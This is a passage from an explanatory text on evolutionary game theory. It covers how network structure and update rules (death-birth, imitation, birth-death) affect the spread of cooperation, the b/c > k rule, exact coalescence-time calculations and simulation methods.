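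The same formulas show why k has to exceed 2. On a ring, where k = 2, they give q = 1, because clusters keep merging until boundaries between cooperators and defectors are vanishingly rare. Selection acts only at those boundaries, so it rarely operates, and the ring needs a separate calculation.

For k above 2, rearranging the formula for q makes the payoffs easy to write down:

(k − 1)q = 1 + (k − 2)x.

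Apart from one neighbour, a cooperator's other k − 1 neighbours have, on average, the same composition as one cooperator plus k − 2 players drawn at random from the population. The same holds for a defector, with one defector in place of the one cooperator.

### One death and one replacement

Suppose a defector dies and j of its k neighbours cooperate. Let Π_C and Π_D be the average payoffs of its cooperating and defecting neighbours. The chance that a cooperator fills the place is

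j(1 + δΠ_C) / [j(1 + δΠ_C) + (k − j)(1 + δΠ_D)] ≈ j/k + δ [j(k − j)/k²](Π_C − Π_D).

The term j/k reflects chance alone. The other term is the effect of selection, and it is zero if all the neighbours have the same strategy, because replacement then has only one possible result.

In the running example with k = 4 and x = 1/2, each competitor has three neighbours besides the dead defector. On average, two of these three cooperate if the competitor is a cooperator, and one does if it is a defector. The cooperator therefore earns 2 × 5 − 4 × 1 = 6 and the defector earns 5. If two of the dead defector's four neighbours cooperate and δ = 0.01, a cooperator wins with probability 0.5024, and the approximation gives 0.5025.

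For a general game, use the mixed-population payoffs f_C = Rx + S(1 − x) and f_D = Tx + P(1 − x). A cooperator next to the dead defector earned S from it, R from the neighbour who is certain to cooperate, and (k − 2)f_C from the rest. A defector in the same position earned 2P + (k − 2)f_D. The gap between them is

A_D = (S − P) + (R − P) + (k − 2)(f_C − f_D).

If the dead player was a cooperator, only the game with that player changes:

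A_C = (R − T) + (R − P) + (k − 2)(f_C − f_D).

It remains to average over j. Under pair approximation, each neighbour of a dead defector cooperates independently with probability q_D, so j(k − j) averages k(k − 1)q_D(1 − q_D). Around a dead cooperator it averages k(k − 1)q(1 − q). Gains minus losses per unit of time are then

x' = δ[(k − 1)/k][(1 − x)q_D(1 − q_D)A_D + xq(1 − q)A_C].

The chance terms have cancelled, as they did at δ = 0. Both (1 − x)q_D and x(1 − q) equal x(1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1). Taking this factor out gives

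x' = δ[(k − 2)/k] x(1 − x)[(1 − q_D)A_D + qA_C].

Finally, insert the settled values of q and q_D and collect terms:

x' = δ [(k + 1)(k − 2)² / (k(k − 1))] x(1 − x)[f_C − f_D + B],

with B = [(k + 1)(R − P) + (S − T)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

The factor in front is positive and sets only the speed. Measuring time in different units removes it, and what remains is

**x' = x(1 − x)[σ_C x − σ_D(1 − x) + B].**

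### The changed payoff table

Apart from its speed, the equation differs from the one for a mixed population only by the constant B. One gets the same equation by taking a mixed population and changing two entries of its payoff table:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player cooperates** | R | S + B |
| **Player defects** | T − B | P |

The network therefore acts like a transfer of B from defectors to cooperators whenever the two meet. This raises σ_C by B and lowers σ_D by B. The signs of the new differences determine which of the four types of game the population effectively plays. A prisoner's dilemma can turn into any of the other three.

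The other copying rules lead to the same q but differ in which players compete. Birth-death updating gives the shortest derivation, because the contests that matter are between a linked cooperator and defector. The cooperator earns S + R + (k − 2)f_C and the defector earns T + P + (k − 2)f_D. Subtracting the second payoff from the first and dividing by k − 2 gives f_C − f_D plus the constant in the last row of this table.

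| Rule | B | Weight of R − P relative to S − T, for k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death-birth | [(k + 1)(R − P) + (S − T)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)] | 5 to 1 |
| Imitation | [(k + 3)(R − P) + 3(S − T)] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)] | 7 to 3 |
| Birth-death and pairwise comparison | [(R − P) + (S − T)] / (k − 2) | 1 to 1 |

Ohtsuki and Nowak interpret B as local competition, which has two effects they call assortativeness and spite. The difference R − P represents assortativeness and comes from the extra neighbour of a player's own type. A cooperator earns R from that neighbour and a defector earns P, so clustering helps whichever strategy does better against itself. The difference S − T represents spite and compares what a cooperator and a defector earn from each other. It is called spite because a player improves its relative position by harming a direct competitor.

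Under birth-death updating, the competitors have played each other, so S − T has the same weight as R − P. Under death-birth updating, they have not, so S − T enters only through their games with the player who died, and its weight is 1/(k + 1) that of R − P.

On a network, R − P is usually the main term that favours cooperators, although it does not appear in the equation for a mixed population.

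In the rowing game from earlier, R = 6, S = −1.5, T = 2.5 and P = 0. On a network with k = 4, death-birth updating gives B = 2.6. This lowers σ_D from 1.5 to −1.1, so rowing spreads from any starting share. Imitation gives B = 2.14 and the same result. Birth-death updating gives B = 1, and rowing spreads if more than 10% of players row at the start, compared with 30% in a mixed population. Birth-death updating can thus help cooperators, and it does so whenever R + S exceeds T + P, meaning that cooperation earns more than defection against an opponent who chooses at random.

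With more than two strategies, the same formulas apply to each pair. For strategies i and j, the payoffs of i against i, i against j, j against i and j against j take the place of R, S, T and P. This gives a matrix of numbers b_ij, which is added to the original payoff matrix. Its diagonal is zero, and b_ji = −b_ij, so whatever one strategy gains in local competition another loses, and the population's average payoff keeps its usual formula. In a zero-sum game the added matrix is a multiple of the original one, so the network changes only the speed of the dynamics. In other games it can change the kind of outcome. Ohtsuki and Nowak give an example of a rock-scissors-paper game whose oscillations grow in a mixed population. On a network with k = 3, death-birth and imitation updating lead to stable coexistence of all three strategies, but birth-death updating does not.

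*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) restates the three matrices, but two of the donation-game equations it derives from them contain errors. The added birth-death term should be −2c/(k − 2), not −c/(k − 2), and the imitation equation is missing the −c of the original game.

### The donation game and the rule b/c > k

In the donation game f_C − f_D = −c, R − P = b − c and S − T = −(b + c). None of these depends on x, so the equation becomes x' = x(1 − x)G, where G is a constant:

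- **Death-birth:** G = k(b − kc) / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]
- **Imitation:** G = k[b − (k + 2)c] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)]
- **Birth-death:** G = −kc / (k − 2)

If G is positive, cooperators take over from any mixed start, and if G is negative, they disappear. So cooperators take over under death-birth if **b/c > k** and under imitation if **b/c > k + 2**, but never under birth-death.

The running example, with b = 5 and c = 1, gives these values of G:

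| Degree | Death-birth | Imitation | Birth-death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0 | −3.00 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.29 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.42 | −1.67 |
| 10 | −0.57 | −0.67 | −1.25 |
| 100 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| No limit | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Degree 4 is low enough for cooperation under death-birth but not under imitation. The sizes of G are only roughly comparable across a row, because each rule has its own speed factor (1.67δ, 1.49δ and 1.33δ for k = 4).

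As k grows, all three columns approach −c, the value in a mixed population. Each player still has the extra neighbour of its own type, but that neighbour is one among many, and B shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. The columns approach −c from different sides, and birth-death on a sparse network is worse for cooperators than random mixing.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) had obtained the same thresholds differently in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, by testing whether the fixation probability of one cooperator in a large finite population of N players exceeds 1/N. Under death-birth updating, it does if b/c > k, and a single defector's fixation probability is then below 1/N.

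They also give an intuitive argument for the rule. Take a cooperator and a defector competing for the same empty place. Among its other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector has, since (k − 1)(q − q_D) = 1. That extra neighbour brings b. The cooperator has paid c to each of its k neighbours, including the one who died. A donation from the dead player would have gone to both competitors, so it makes no difference. The cooperator is therefore ahead by

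b − kc.

A cooperator loses c for each neighbour, so it loses more when its degree is higher, while the number of extra cooperators among its neighbours stays at one. Raising b helps because that extra neighbour gives it b.

Ohtsuki and colleagues note that the condition b/c > k resembles Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping relatives if b/c > 1/r, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient. Here 1/k takes the place of r. The resemblance depends on the model. In an earlier model by van Baalen and Rand, in which some places on the network are empty, a few cooperators can invade if b/c > k²/(k − 1). For k = 4, this threshold is 5.33 instead of 4. It applies only to whether rare cooperators increase, whereas fixation depends on the whole path to takeover.

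### Why birth-death never favours donors

Under birth-death the competitors are linked to each other. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector now has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both receive the same number of donations, and the cooperator is behind by its total cost, kc. With k = 4 and x = 1/2, the payoffs in the two kinds of contest are:

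| Competitors | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two neighbours of a dead defector | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Two neighbours of a dead cooperator | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| A linked cooperator and defector | 6 | 10 | −4 |

Under birth-death updating, cooperators lose even though they earn more on average than defectors. In this example the average cooperator has 2.67 cooperating neighbours and earns 9.33, while the average defector earns 6.67. But the highest-earning cooperators are surrounded by other cooperators, so their offspring mostly replace cooperators and leave the share x unchanged. Only players at the boundary between cooperators and defectors can change x, and there the defectors earn more.

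Imitation combines both kinds of contest. Averaged over all updates, the contests between neighbours of the player who is reconsidering have weight k, and those involving that player have weight 2. The total advantage of cooperators is proportional to

k(b − kc) − 2kc = k[b − (k + 2)c],

and the threshold rises from k to k + 2. Ohtsuki and colleagues reach the same number by adding a link from each player to itself. Such a loop has two ends, so it adds 2 to the degree, and the rule that b/c must exceed the degree then covers both cases.

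Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak expect the success of cooperators to depend on which step uses payoffs, not on the order of birth and death that gives the rules their names. Cooperators benefit when a random step is followed by one that depends on payoffs. The random step picks a place, and the players around it, who need not be neighbours of each other, then compete to fill it. If payoffs instead decide who dies and a random neighbour fills the place, cooperators fare badly even though death comes first, because players again compete with their own neighbours.

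This distinction also holds for games played in groups. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) shows that under death-birth updating, a strategy grows according to how much more its players earn than their neighbours' neighbours, not their immediate neighbours.

### Coexistence and dividing lines

In the donation game G is constant, so one strategy always takes over. Other prisoner's dilemmas allow more. Take R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1, which give σ_C = −3 and σ_D = 1. A mixed population ends in full defection. With k = 3 and death-birth updating,

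B = [4 × (5 − 1) + (0 − 8)] / (4 × 1) = 2,

and the bracket in the population equation is

−3x − (1 − x) + 2 = 1 − 2x.

The share of cooperators, x, increases when it is below 1/2 and decreases when it is above 1/2, so the two strategies coexist at x = 1/2. In the changed payoff table, S is 2 and T is 6, and the payoff differences have the same signs as in a snowdrift game.

The result also depends on the degree k. With k = 4, B falls to 1.2 and only 10% of players cooperate at the rest point. With k = 5, B is 0.89, which is too small to offset σ_D = 1, and cooperators die out. The copying rule matters as much as the degree. For k = 3, B is −4 under birth-death and exactly zero under imitation, so under imitation the network changes only the speed of the dynamics.

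Now change S to −2 and T to 6, leaving R and P as they were. It is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the temptation to defect is now stronger against defectors (3) than against cooperators (1). For k = 3 under death-birth, B is again 2, and the bracket is

−x − 3(1 − x) + 2 = 2x − 1.

Cooperators now take over if they start as more than half of the population and vanish if they start as less than half. Ohtsuki and Nowak give a similar example in which the threshold is 5/7.

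For games like these, "selection favours cooperation" needs a more precise meaning. If Nδ is much smaller than 1, a single cooperator has a fixation probability above 1/N exactly when x increases at x = 1/3 in the population equation, as Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak show for death-birth updating. In the game where the strategies coexist, x increases at 1/3 and decreases at 2/3, so a lone cooperator among defectors and a lone defector among cooperators are both more likely to take over than under neutral drift.

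If Nδ is large and δ is small, the population equation describes the movement of x well, and the strategies can coexist for a long time. With δ = 0.01, this requires a network of many thousands of players. The distinction disappears in the donation game because G has the same sign at every x.

### Playing with some players and copying others

So far, the degree k has been both the number of players with whom someone plays and the number who compete to pass on their strategy. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak separate these two numbers by placing the same players on two regular networks. Each player has h partners in the playing network and g neighbours in the copying network, with l people belonging to both groups. They assume that g is at least 3 and that the shared links also form a regular network.

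Players become alike only through copying, so if game partners never copy each other, they meet cooperators as often as they would in a well-mixed population.

The intuitive argument for b/c > k needs little change. Two copying neighbours of a dead player compete for its place. The cooperator again has one extra cooperator among its other copying neighbours. But that extra cooperator donates only if it is also a playing partner, which has probability l/g. The expected gain is bl/g and the cost is hc, so death-birth favours cooperation if

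**b/c > hg/l.**

Under imitation, cooperation wins if b/c > h(g + 2)/l. Under birth-death, cooperation again never wins, because the gain of bl/g is cancelled by the chance l/g that the competing defector also receives the cooperator's donation.

| Playing partners (h) | Copying neighbours (g) | Shared (l) | b/c needed, death-birth | b/c needed, imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
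| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | Never enough | Never enough |

Under death-birth, adding four partners whom a player never copies doubles the threshold from 4 to 8, because a cooperator donates to each at cost c and none is more likely than average to cooperate. Adding four copying neighbours with whom the player never plays also doubles it, because the extra cooperator is now as likely to be one of these neighbours, who donate nothing to the player, as one of those who play. Under imitation, adding playing partners raises the threshold more than adding copying neighbours.

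For given h and g, more overlap always helps cooperation. Since l cannot exceed either of them, the threshold is lowest when the two networks are identical and have as few links as possible. As the overlap shrinks relative to h or g, the population behaves more like a mixed one. Counting someone's contacts is therefore not enough to apply the rule. If someone played with four colleagues but copied four celebrities, no ratio of benefit to cost would sustain cooperation for that person.

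Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak checked the thresholds on random regular networks, with 15 million simulation runs for each setting. The critical value of c/b was about 0.018 below the formula's prediction with 100 players and 0.0035 below it with 500, so the error comes mostly from the size of the population.

Mismatched networks may not harm cooperation in every model. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* reports simulations in which players play with their immediate neighbours but copy from further and further away. In public goods games, where groups share the return on what their members contribute, cooperation under death-birth and imitation first fell as the copying range grew, then recovered or at least stopped falling. The formula hg/l does not predict such a recovery, but it applies to the donation game under weak selection.

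### Games that change during play

In recent models, the payoff table can change. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, study changes with outside causes, such as seasons. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, only the average over the games matters. If every game is scaled to R = 1 and P = 0, a cooperator is more likely to take over than a defector when the average of (T − R) + (P − S) is below 2/(k − 1), which for a single donation game is b/c > k again. Players' own behaviour can also change the game. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions*, mutual cooperation moves a pair to a donation game with a higher b, and simulations that also include reputation show substantially more cooperation. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary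 games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, study the opposite case, where cooperation enriches a link and a rich link rewards defection. They use strong selection and extend pair approximation to track the state of each link as well as the strategies at its ends. In one set of simulations, the population on a complete graph reached full cooperation or full defection, depending on the starting share. On a random network of degree 10, cooperation rose from every start they tried, and at degree 4 the population settled at an intermediate level. The extended pair approximation predicted both changes but was less accurate on a square lattice, which has many short loops.

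## Checking the degree threshold by exact calculation and simulation

The rule b/c > k comes from an approximation for an infinitely large network without short loops. To check it on an actual network of, say, 100 people, one can solve a set of linear equations, which gives the exact threshold under weak selection, or simulate the copying process many times and count how often cooperation spreads. Both methods apply to players who copy their neighbours, as in the population equation, and not to the per-player equations. The calculations below use death-birth updating and averaged payoffs unless otherwise stated.

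### The benchmark of 1/N

On a finite network, chance alone eventually gives everyone the same strategy. Both methods therefore compare the fixation probability ρ_C of one randomly placed cooperator with its value under neutral drift. That value is 1/N because the strategy of one of the N initial players eventually spreads to everyone, and a randomly placed cooperator has a 1/N chance of being that player.

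A fixation probability can exceed 1/N and still be small. In a network of 100 players, a probability of 0.012 counts as success, although the cooperators die out in 98.8% of attempts. In the donation game, however, when a lone cooperator's fixation probability is above 1/N, a lone defector's is below it. Allen and colleagues show that this also holds under weak selection on irregular networks.

Many simulations start from an even mix instead of a single cooperator, which changes the benchmark. According to *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026), the benchmark is then the initial share of cooperators, with each player weighted by how likely its strategy is to spread under neutral drift. On a regular network all the weights are equal, so the benchmark for an even mix is 1/2. The critical ratio can also depend on where the initial cooperators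 are.

### Tracing strategies back to a common source

Under neutral drift, a player inherits its strategy from the neighbour that last filled its place, which inherited it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Traced backwards in time, this line of descent is a random walk on the network. If the walks from two players meet, the players have the same strategy because they inherited it from the same source.

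The coalescence time τ_vw is the average number of steps until walkers starting at v and w meet. At each step a coin toss picks one of the two walkers, who moves to a random neighbour. This gives one equation for each pair of different players:

τ_vw = 1 + ½ × (average of τ between v's neighbours and w) + ½ × (average of τ between v and w's neighbours),

with τ_vv = 0. Allen and colleagues prove that τ_vw also measures something in forward time. If a single random player starts as a cooperator, τ_vw is the expected number of death-birth steps during which v and w have different strategies before one strategy takes over. If the whole process lasts T steps on average, v and w agree for T − τ_vw of them.

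Under death-birth updating, a player competes with players two steps away. Let t_n be the expected meeting time of two walkers who start at the two ends of a random n-step walk. (On an irregular network, the walk's starting point is chosen in proportion to degree.) Selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more, on average over the process, than a player two steps away from it:

−cT + b(T − t_1) > −c(T − t_2) + b(T − t_3).

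On the left, the cooperator pays c the whole time and receives b while its neighbour also cooperates. On the right, the competitor pays c only while it cooperates. It receives b from its own neighbours, who are three steps from the first cooperator. T cancels, and what remains is the critical ratio:

**(b/c)\* = t_2 / (t_3 − t_1).**

Cooperation needs b/c above this value. If t_3 is no larger than t_1, no benefit is large enough. The same times also give the size of the effect:

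ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (δ/2N)[b(t_3 − t_1) − c t_2].

### A ring of six players

On a ring, the meeting time depends only on the distance between the walkers. A ring of six players has 15 pairs but only three distinct distances, so three equations are enough.

| Distance | Meeting time | Its equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 1 + ½(0 + 8) |
| 2 | 8 | 1 + ½(5 + 9) |
| 3 | 9 | 1 + ½(8 + 8) |

A one-step walk always ends next to where it began, so t_1 = 5. A two-step walk returns to its start half of the time and otherwise ends at distance 2, so t_2 = ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4. A three-step walk ends at distance 1 with probability 3/4 and at distance 3 with probability 1/4, so t_3 = ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 9 = 6. The critical ratio is

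4 / (6 − 5) = 4,

although every player has only two neighbours. Someone who applied b/c > k here would be wrong by a factor of two.

With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation is just above the threshold, and the formula gives ρ_C ≈ 1/6 + δ/12. We can check this independently because cooperators on the ring always form one unbroken stretch, and tracking its length gives the fixation probability at any selection strength. At δ = 0.01, this probability is 0.16747 and the weak-selection formula gives 0.16750. At δ = 0.1, the probability is 0.1723 and the formula gives 0.1750.

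### Regular networks of any size

For regular networks there is no need to solve the equations pair by pair. Allen and colleagues derive a relation between successive meeting times, which on a regular network becomes

t_(n+1) = t_n + N r_n − 1,

at least for the first three steps, where r_n is the probability that an n-step walk ends where it started. A walk of no steps is already home (r_0 = 1), a one-step walk never is (r_1 = 0), and a two-step walk returns with probability 1/k. Starting from t_0 = 0, this gives t_1 = N − 1, t_2 = N − 2 and t_3 = N + N/k − 3. The critical ratio is therefore

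**(b/c)\* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2).**

| Players | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2.50 | 10 | Never |
| 20 | 2.25 | 6 | Never |
| 100 | 2.04 | 4.26 | 12.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 4.02 | 10.18 |
| No limit | 2 | 4 | 10 |

With k = 4, the running example's ratio of 5 is high enough only on networks of more than 32 players, so it is enough for 100 players but too low for 20. If every player is linked to at least half of the population (k ≥ N/2), no ratio is high enough.

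The complete graph is the simplest example of why small populations are bad for cooperators. A defector there can receive donations from every cooperator, while a cooperator has one fewer potential donor because it can't donate to itself. This difference is negligible in a population of millions but not among 20 players.

For k = 4, the exact critical value of c/b is 0.015 below 1/k with 100 players and 0.003 below it with 500. These differences are close to the errors of 0.018 and 0.0035 in Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak's simulations.

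The same method confirms that birth-death updating never favours donors on a regular network. The competitors are now neighbours, so every walk on the right-hand side of the condition is one step shorter, and the ratio becomes t_1/(t_2 − t_1) = −(N − 1). Because this ratio is negative, no positive benefit can make selection favour donors.

The critical ratio shows whether selection helps cooperators, but not by how much. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns against ranking networks by this ratio alone. The critical ratio is 4 for the ring of six and 4.26 for a network of 100 players with four neighbours each. Yet at b = 5 and δ = 0.01, selection raises the fixation probability by 0.5% of its neutral value on the ring and by 8.5% on the larger network.

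For games other than the donation game, Allen and colleagues convert the critical ratio into a number

σ = [(b/c)\* + 1] / [(b/c)\* − 1].

This σ is a property of the network and is unrelated to σ_C and σ_D. A lone cooperator is then more likely to take over than a lone defector if σR + S > T + σP. For the prisoner's dilemma with R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1, the population equation with k = 3 predicted that cooperators and defectors would coexist in exactly equal proportions. On an infinite network, σ is 2 and both sides of the inequality equal 10, so neither strategy has the advantage. With 100 players, σ falls to 1.94 and defectors have a slight advantage.

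### A simulation recipe

A simulation is the way to check these predictions at realistic selection strengths, and for rules or games that the exact method doesn't cover. For death-birth updating, one run goes as follows:

1. Make everyone a defector except one randomly chosen player, who cooperates.
2. Pick a random player to die.
3. Calculate the average payoff of each of its neighbours from the current strategies, including the game with the player who died. Turn each payoff into fitness, 1 + δ × payoff.
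4. Pick one of these neighbours with probability proportional to fitness, and copy its strategy into the empty place.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until everyone has the same strategy, and record which one won.

Each update needs only k payoffs, so its computing time does not grow with the size of the network. Some programs save time by storing each player's last payoff. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* uses this method and notes that the results can change considerably if the stored payoffs start at a fixed value such as zero instead of being calculated from the initial strategies.

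Allen and colleagues ran 500,000 trials for each network and each value of b, with c = 1. They used δ = 0.025 in one set of trials, and in another they used 0.01 for averaged payoffs and 0.001 for summed payoffs, because sums over many neighbours can be large. They stopped any trial that reached 400,000 steps. With 100 players, that limit is far longer than a neutral takeover, which usually takes on the order of 10,000 steps.

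The number of runs needed depends on the gap between ρ_C and 1/N. The table lists the number of runs at which this gap equals three standard errors, for k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.025.

| Players | 1/N | Predicted ρ_C | Runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.0500 | 0.0481 | About 117,000 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0121 | About 24,000 |

A few hundred runs would be too few to detect the gap in either case. Halving δ halves the gap and so quadruples the number of runs needed. To locate the threshold, one can simulate several values of b above and below the predicted value and find where N × ρ_C crosses 1.

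The number of steps and the number of runs that still had both strategies at the cut-off are worth recording along with the winner. These unfinished runs do not count as failures of cooperation, and many of them suggest that the two strategies coexist. The share of cooperators' neighbours who cooperate is also useful, because it can be compared with the value predicted by pair approximation.

Two tests catch most programming errors. With δ = 0, the fixation probability must be 1/N. On the ring of six with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.1, it must be 0.172. For this second test, 500,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.0005, small enough to distinguish 0.172 from the neutral value of 0.167.

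### Triangles

Pair approximation assumes that a player's neighbours are not linked to each other, but in most social networks many of them are. These links do not invalidate b/c > k for the donation game on a regular network under weak selection, because the exact formula contains only N and k. Triangles affect r_3, the probability that a random walk returns to its starting point in three steps. This probability first appears in t_4, and the condition for the donation game uses terms only up to t_3.

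Triangles do matter when a player's payoff depends on players beyond its immediate neighbours. In a public goods game, each player's neighbourhood forms a group, so a player also shares groups with its neighbours' neighbours. Comparing its payoff with that of a competitor two steps away then involves walks of four steps, and r_3 enters the calculation. Wang and colleagues use this game to show where pair approximation fails. The exact threshold on a regular network depends on the clustering coefficient, which measures how common triangles are, but the threshold from pair approximation does not.

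### Strong selection

At higher δ, the fixation probability can be a poor guide to what an observer would see. On Wang and colleagues' 100 × 100 lattice with R = 1, T = 1.7 and S = P = 0, a run soon reaches fixation at δ = 0.01, but at δ = 0.1 the two strategies coexist and fixation may not occur in any reasonable time. In that case, it is better to record the share of cooperators, averaged over a long period after the initial changes have died down.

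Coexistence by itself is consistent with the population equation, which has a stable rest point at x = 0.47 if each player on this lattice has four neighbours. The exact criterion also gives defectors a slight edge, since σR is 1.67 and T is 1.7. Weak-selection theory cannot predict the shape of the clusters at δ = 0.1 or the share of cooperators that they sustain.

The extreme case is Nowak and May's rule of always copying the highest earner in the neighbourhood. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, reran Nowak and May's model with R = 1, S = P = 0 and summed payoffs. Each player had eight neighbours, either the players on the surrounding squares of a 100 × 100 lattice or random players on a regular network of the same size. On average, half the players cooperated at the start, and each setting had 1,000 runs of 100 rounds.

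Weak-selection theory with death-birth updating cannot tell these two networks apart. They have the same N and k, so on both of them cooperators have the advantage if T is below 1.29. In the simulations the networks differed greatly:

| Temptation T | Cooperators on the lattice | Cooperators on the random network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.10 | High | About 92% |
| 1.45 | High | 19% |
| 1.60 | 43% | About 0.1% |
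| 1.65 | 21% | About 0.1% |
| 1.67 | 0.02% | About 0.1% |

The copying rule differs from death-birth, and the strength of selection differs too, so we cannot attribute the whole contrast to strength. But the gap between the two columns must come from how the links are arranged, because both columns have the same degree, size, game and rule.

The collapse on the lattice happens close to T = 5/3, and a 3 × 3 block of cooperators among defectors helps to explain why. The cooperator in the centre has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8, one in the middle of a side earns 5, and one at a corner earns 3. The best-placed defector outside the block touches three cooperators and earns 3T. If 3T is below 5, that defector copies the neighbour who earns 5, and the block grows. If 3T is between 5 and 8, the block stays the same, because the defectors keep defecting and the cooperators copy the one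 in the centre, who earns 8.

Above T = 5/3, Segovia-Martin found that the only cooperators left on the lattice were in such rectangles. On the random network, most were in stars, in which one cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours. Segovia-Martin attributes the collapse to the breakdown of the smaller and less regular clusters that dominate just below the threshold, not to a change in the blocks.

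The average share of cooperators does not show how few runs ended with any. A share of 0.02% is, on average, two players out of 10,000, but the smallest surviving block has nine. So at most about a fifth of the runs can have contained a surviving block, and the rest ended without cooperators. Recording the outcome of each run separately would show this.

### Updating all at once or one at a time

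Nowak and May had all players update at the same moment. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in shifting patterns, and for some payoffs the share of cooperators approached the same value whatever the starting conditions. In 1993, Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that natural populations rarely have anything that makes everyone act at once.

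They tested the objection on a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators with one defector in the centre. With simultaneous updating, they reproduced Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern, which still contained both strategies after 217 generations. They then let at most one player update at a time, keeping the payoffs, the copying rule and the average rate of updating the same. Everyone defected within about a hundred generations. They report the same outcome for every starting arrangement with at least one defector. A likely reason is that updating one at a time makes the edges of clusters ragged, and a defector in a notch touches more cooperators than one beside a straight edge.

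Huberman and Glance also considered whether simultaneous updating could represent delays in information. When players updated one at a time using outdated scores, longer delays led to more cooperation, but the dynamics still differed from those of simultaneous updating.

Nowak and colleagues replied that their essential results still hold in continuous time, when players have random positions in two or three dimensions, and when the highest earner does not always win. *More Spatial Games*, from 1994, explores the same variations. It also finds that a strategy can earn more on average and still decline steadily toward extinction, as cooperators do under birth-death updating.

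Huberman and Glance showed that one striking result depends on the timing of updates. This can be true even if, as the reply claims, coexistence in general does not depend on timing. Segovia-Martin's frozen blocks partly support the reply, even though those simulations used simultaneous updating. If no player in or next to a block would change strategy, the order in which they update makes no difference. Timing can still affect whether such a block forms, and it matters most for patterns that keep moving.

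The objection does not apply to the rule b/c > k, because death-birth updating replaces one player at a time. For new simulations, random one-at-a-time updating is the safer default. It also prevents the population from getting trapped in oscillations, according to *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*.

### The snowdrift game on a lattice

The population equation shows how the update rule can account for Hauert and Doebeli's finding that a lattice often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. With R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0, the constant B that the network adds to the advantage of cooperating is, under birth-death updating or pairwise comparison,

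B = (b − 3c/2) / (k − 2).

So the network helps cooperators if b/c is above 3/2 and harms them if it is below. The degree changes only the size of the effect. Under death-birth and imitation updating, R − P has more weight, and B is positive for every b above c. Ohtsuki and Nowak conclude that a network always helps cooperators under these two rules. The table gives the share of cooperators at the stable rest point for k = 4.

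| b/c | Mixed population | Birth-death or pairwise comparison | Imitation | Death-birth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 33% | 17% | 55% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 79% | 90% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

One of Hauert and Doebeli's rules was pairwise comparison, so the equation predicts a reduction at low b/c. Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that the agreement is only qualitative because Hauert and Doebeli did not use weak selection.

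The snowdrift game, where a player does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours, also differs from the prisoner's dilemma in its spatial patterns. EvoLudo shows small, thread-like clusters. The disputed choice of update timing also matters in EvoLudo's simulations where each player has its own probability of cooperating instead of a fixed strategy. With simultaneous updating, they report an average probability of roughly 10% on the lattice, for payoffs that sustain 30% in a mixed population. When players update one at a time, the lattice raises cooperation instead. A study of this game that reports only "a lattice" and "imitation" therefore leaves out two choices that can each reverse its result.

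### How large a network the exact method can handle

For a regular network, the formula with N and k is enough. For any other network, one has to solve for the coalescence time of each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs of players. With 1,000 players that means 499,500 equations, and storing every coefficient would take about two terabytes of memory. The number of operations needed to solve them by ordinary elimination grows as N^6, so doubling the number of players multiplies the work by 64.

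But nearly all of those coefficients are zero, because each equation involves only pairs in which one walker has moved to a neighbouring position. Allen and colleagues used an approximate solver that exploits this. On a 2011 laptop, it took 12 seconds for 1,000 players with an average degree of 4, and two minutes for 2,000. Doubling the average degree of the larger network to 8 raised the time to 280 seconds.

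Some networks take much longer to analyze than their size suggests. On a computer with 256 gigabytes of memory, a social network of 5,253 people took about 3.5 hours, but a network of 4,159 scientists linked by joint papers took 23 hours. Allen and colleagues suspect that the equations for the scientists' network are badly conditioned, meaning that small numerical errors have large effects.

Wang and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation on a personal laptop at around 1,000 players, and the largest network in the literature at about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000 players. A simulation of that size is good for measuring the long-run share of cooperators but not the probability of fixation, because the benchmark would be 1/160,000, and estimating so small a probability to within 10% would take about 16 million runs.

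## Handling networks whose players have different numbers of neighbours

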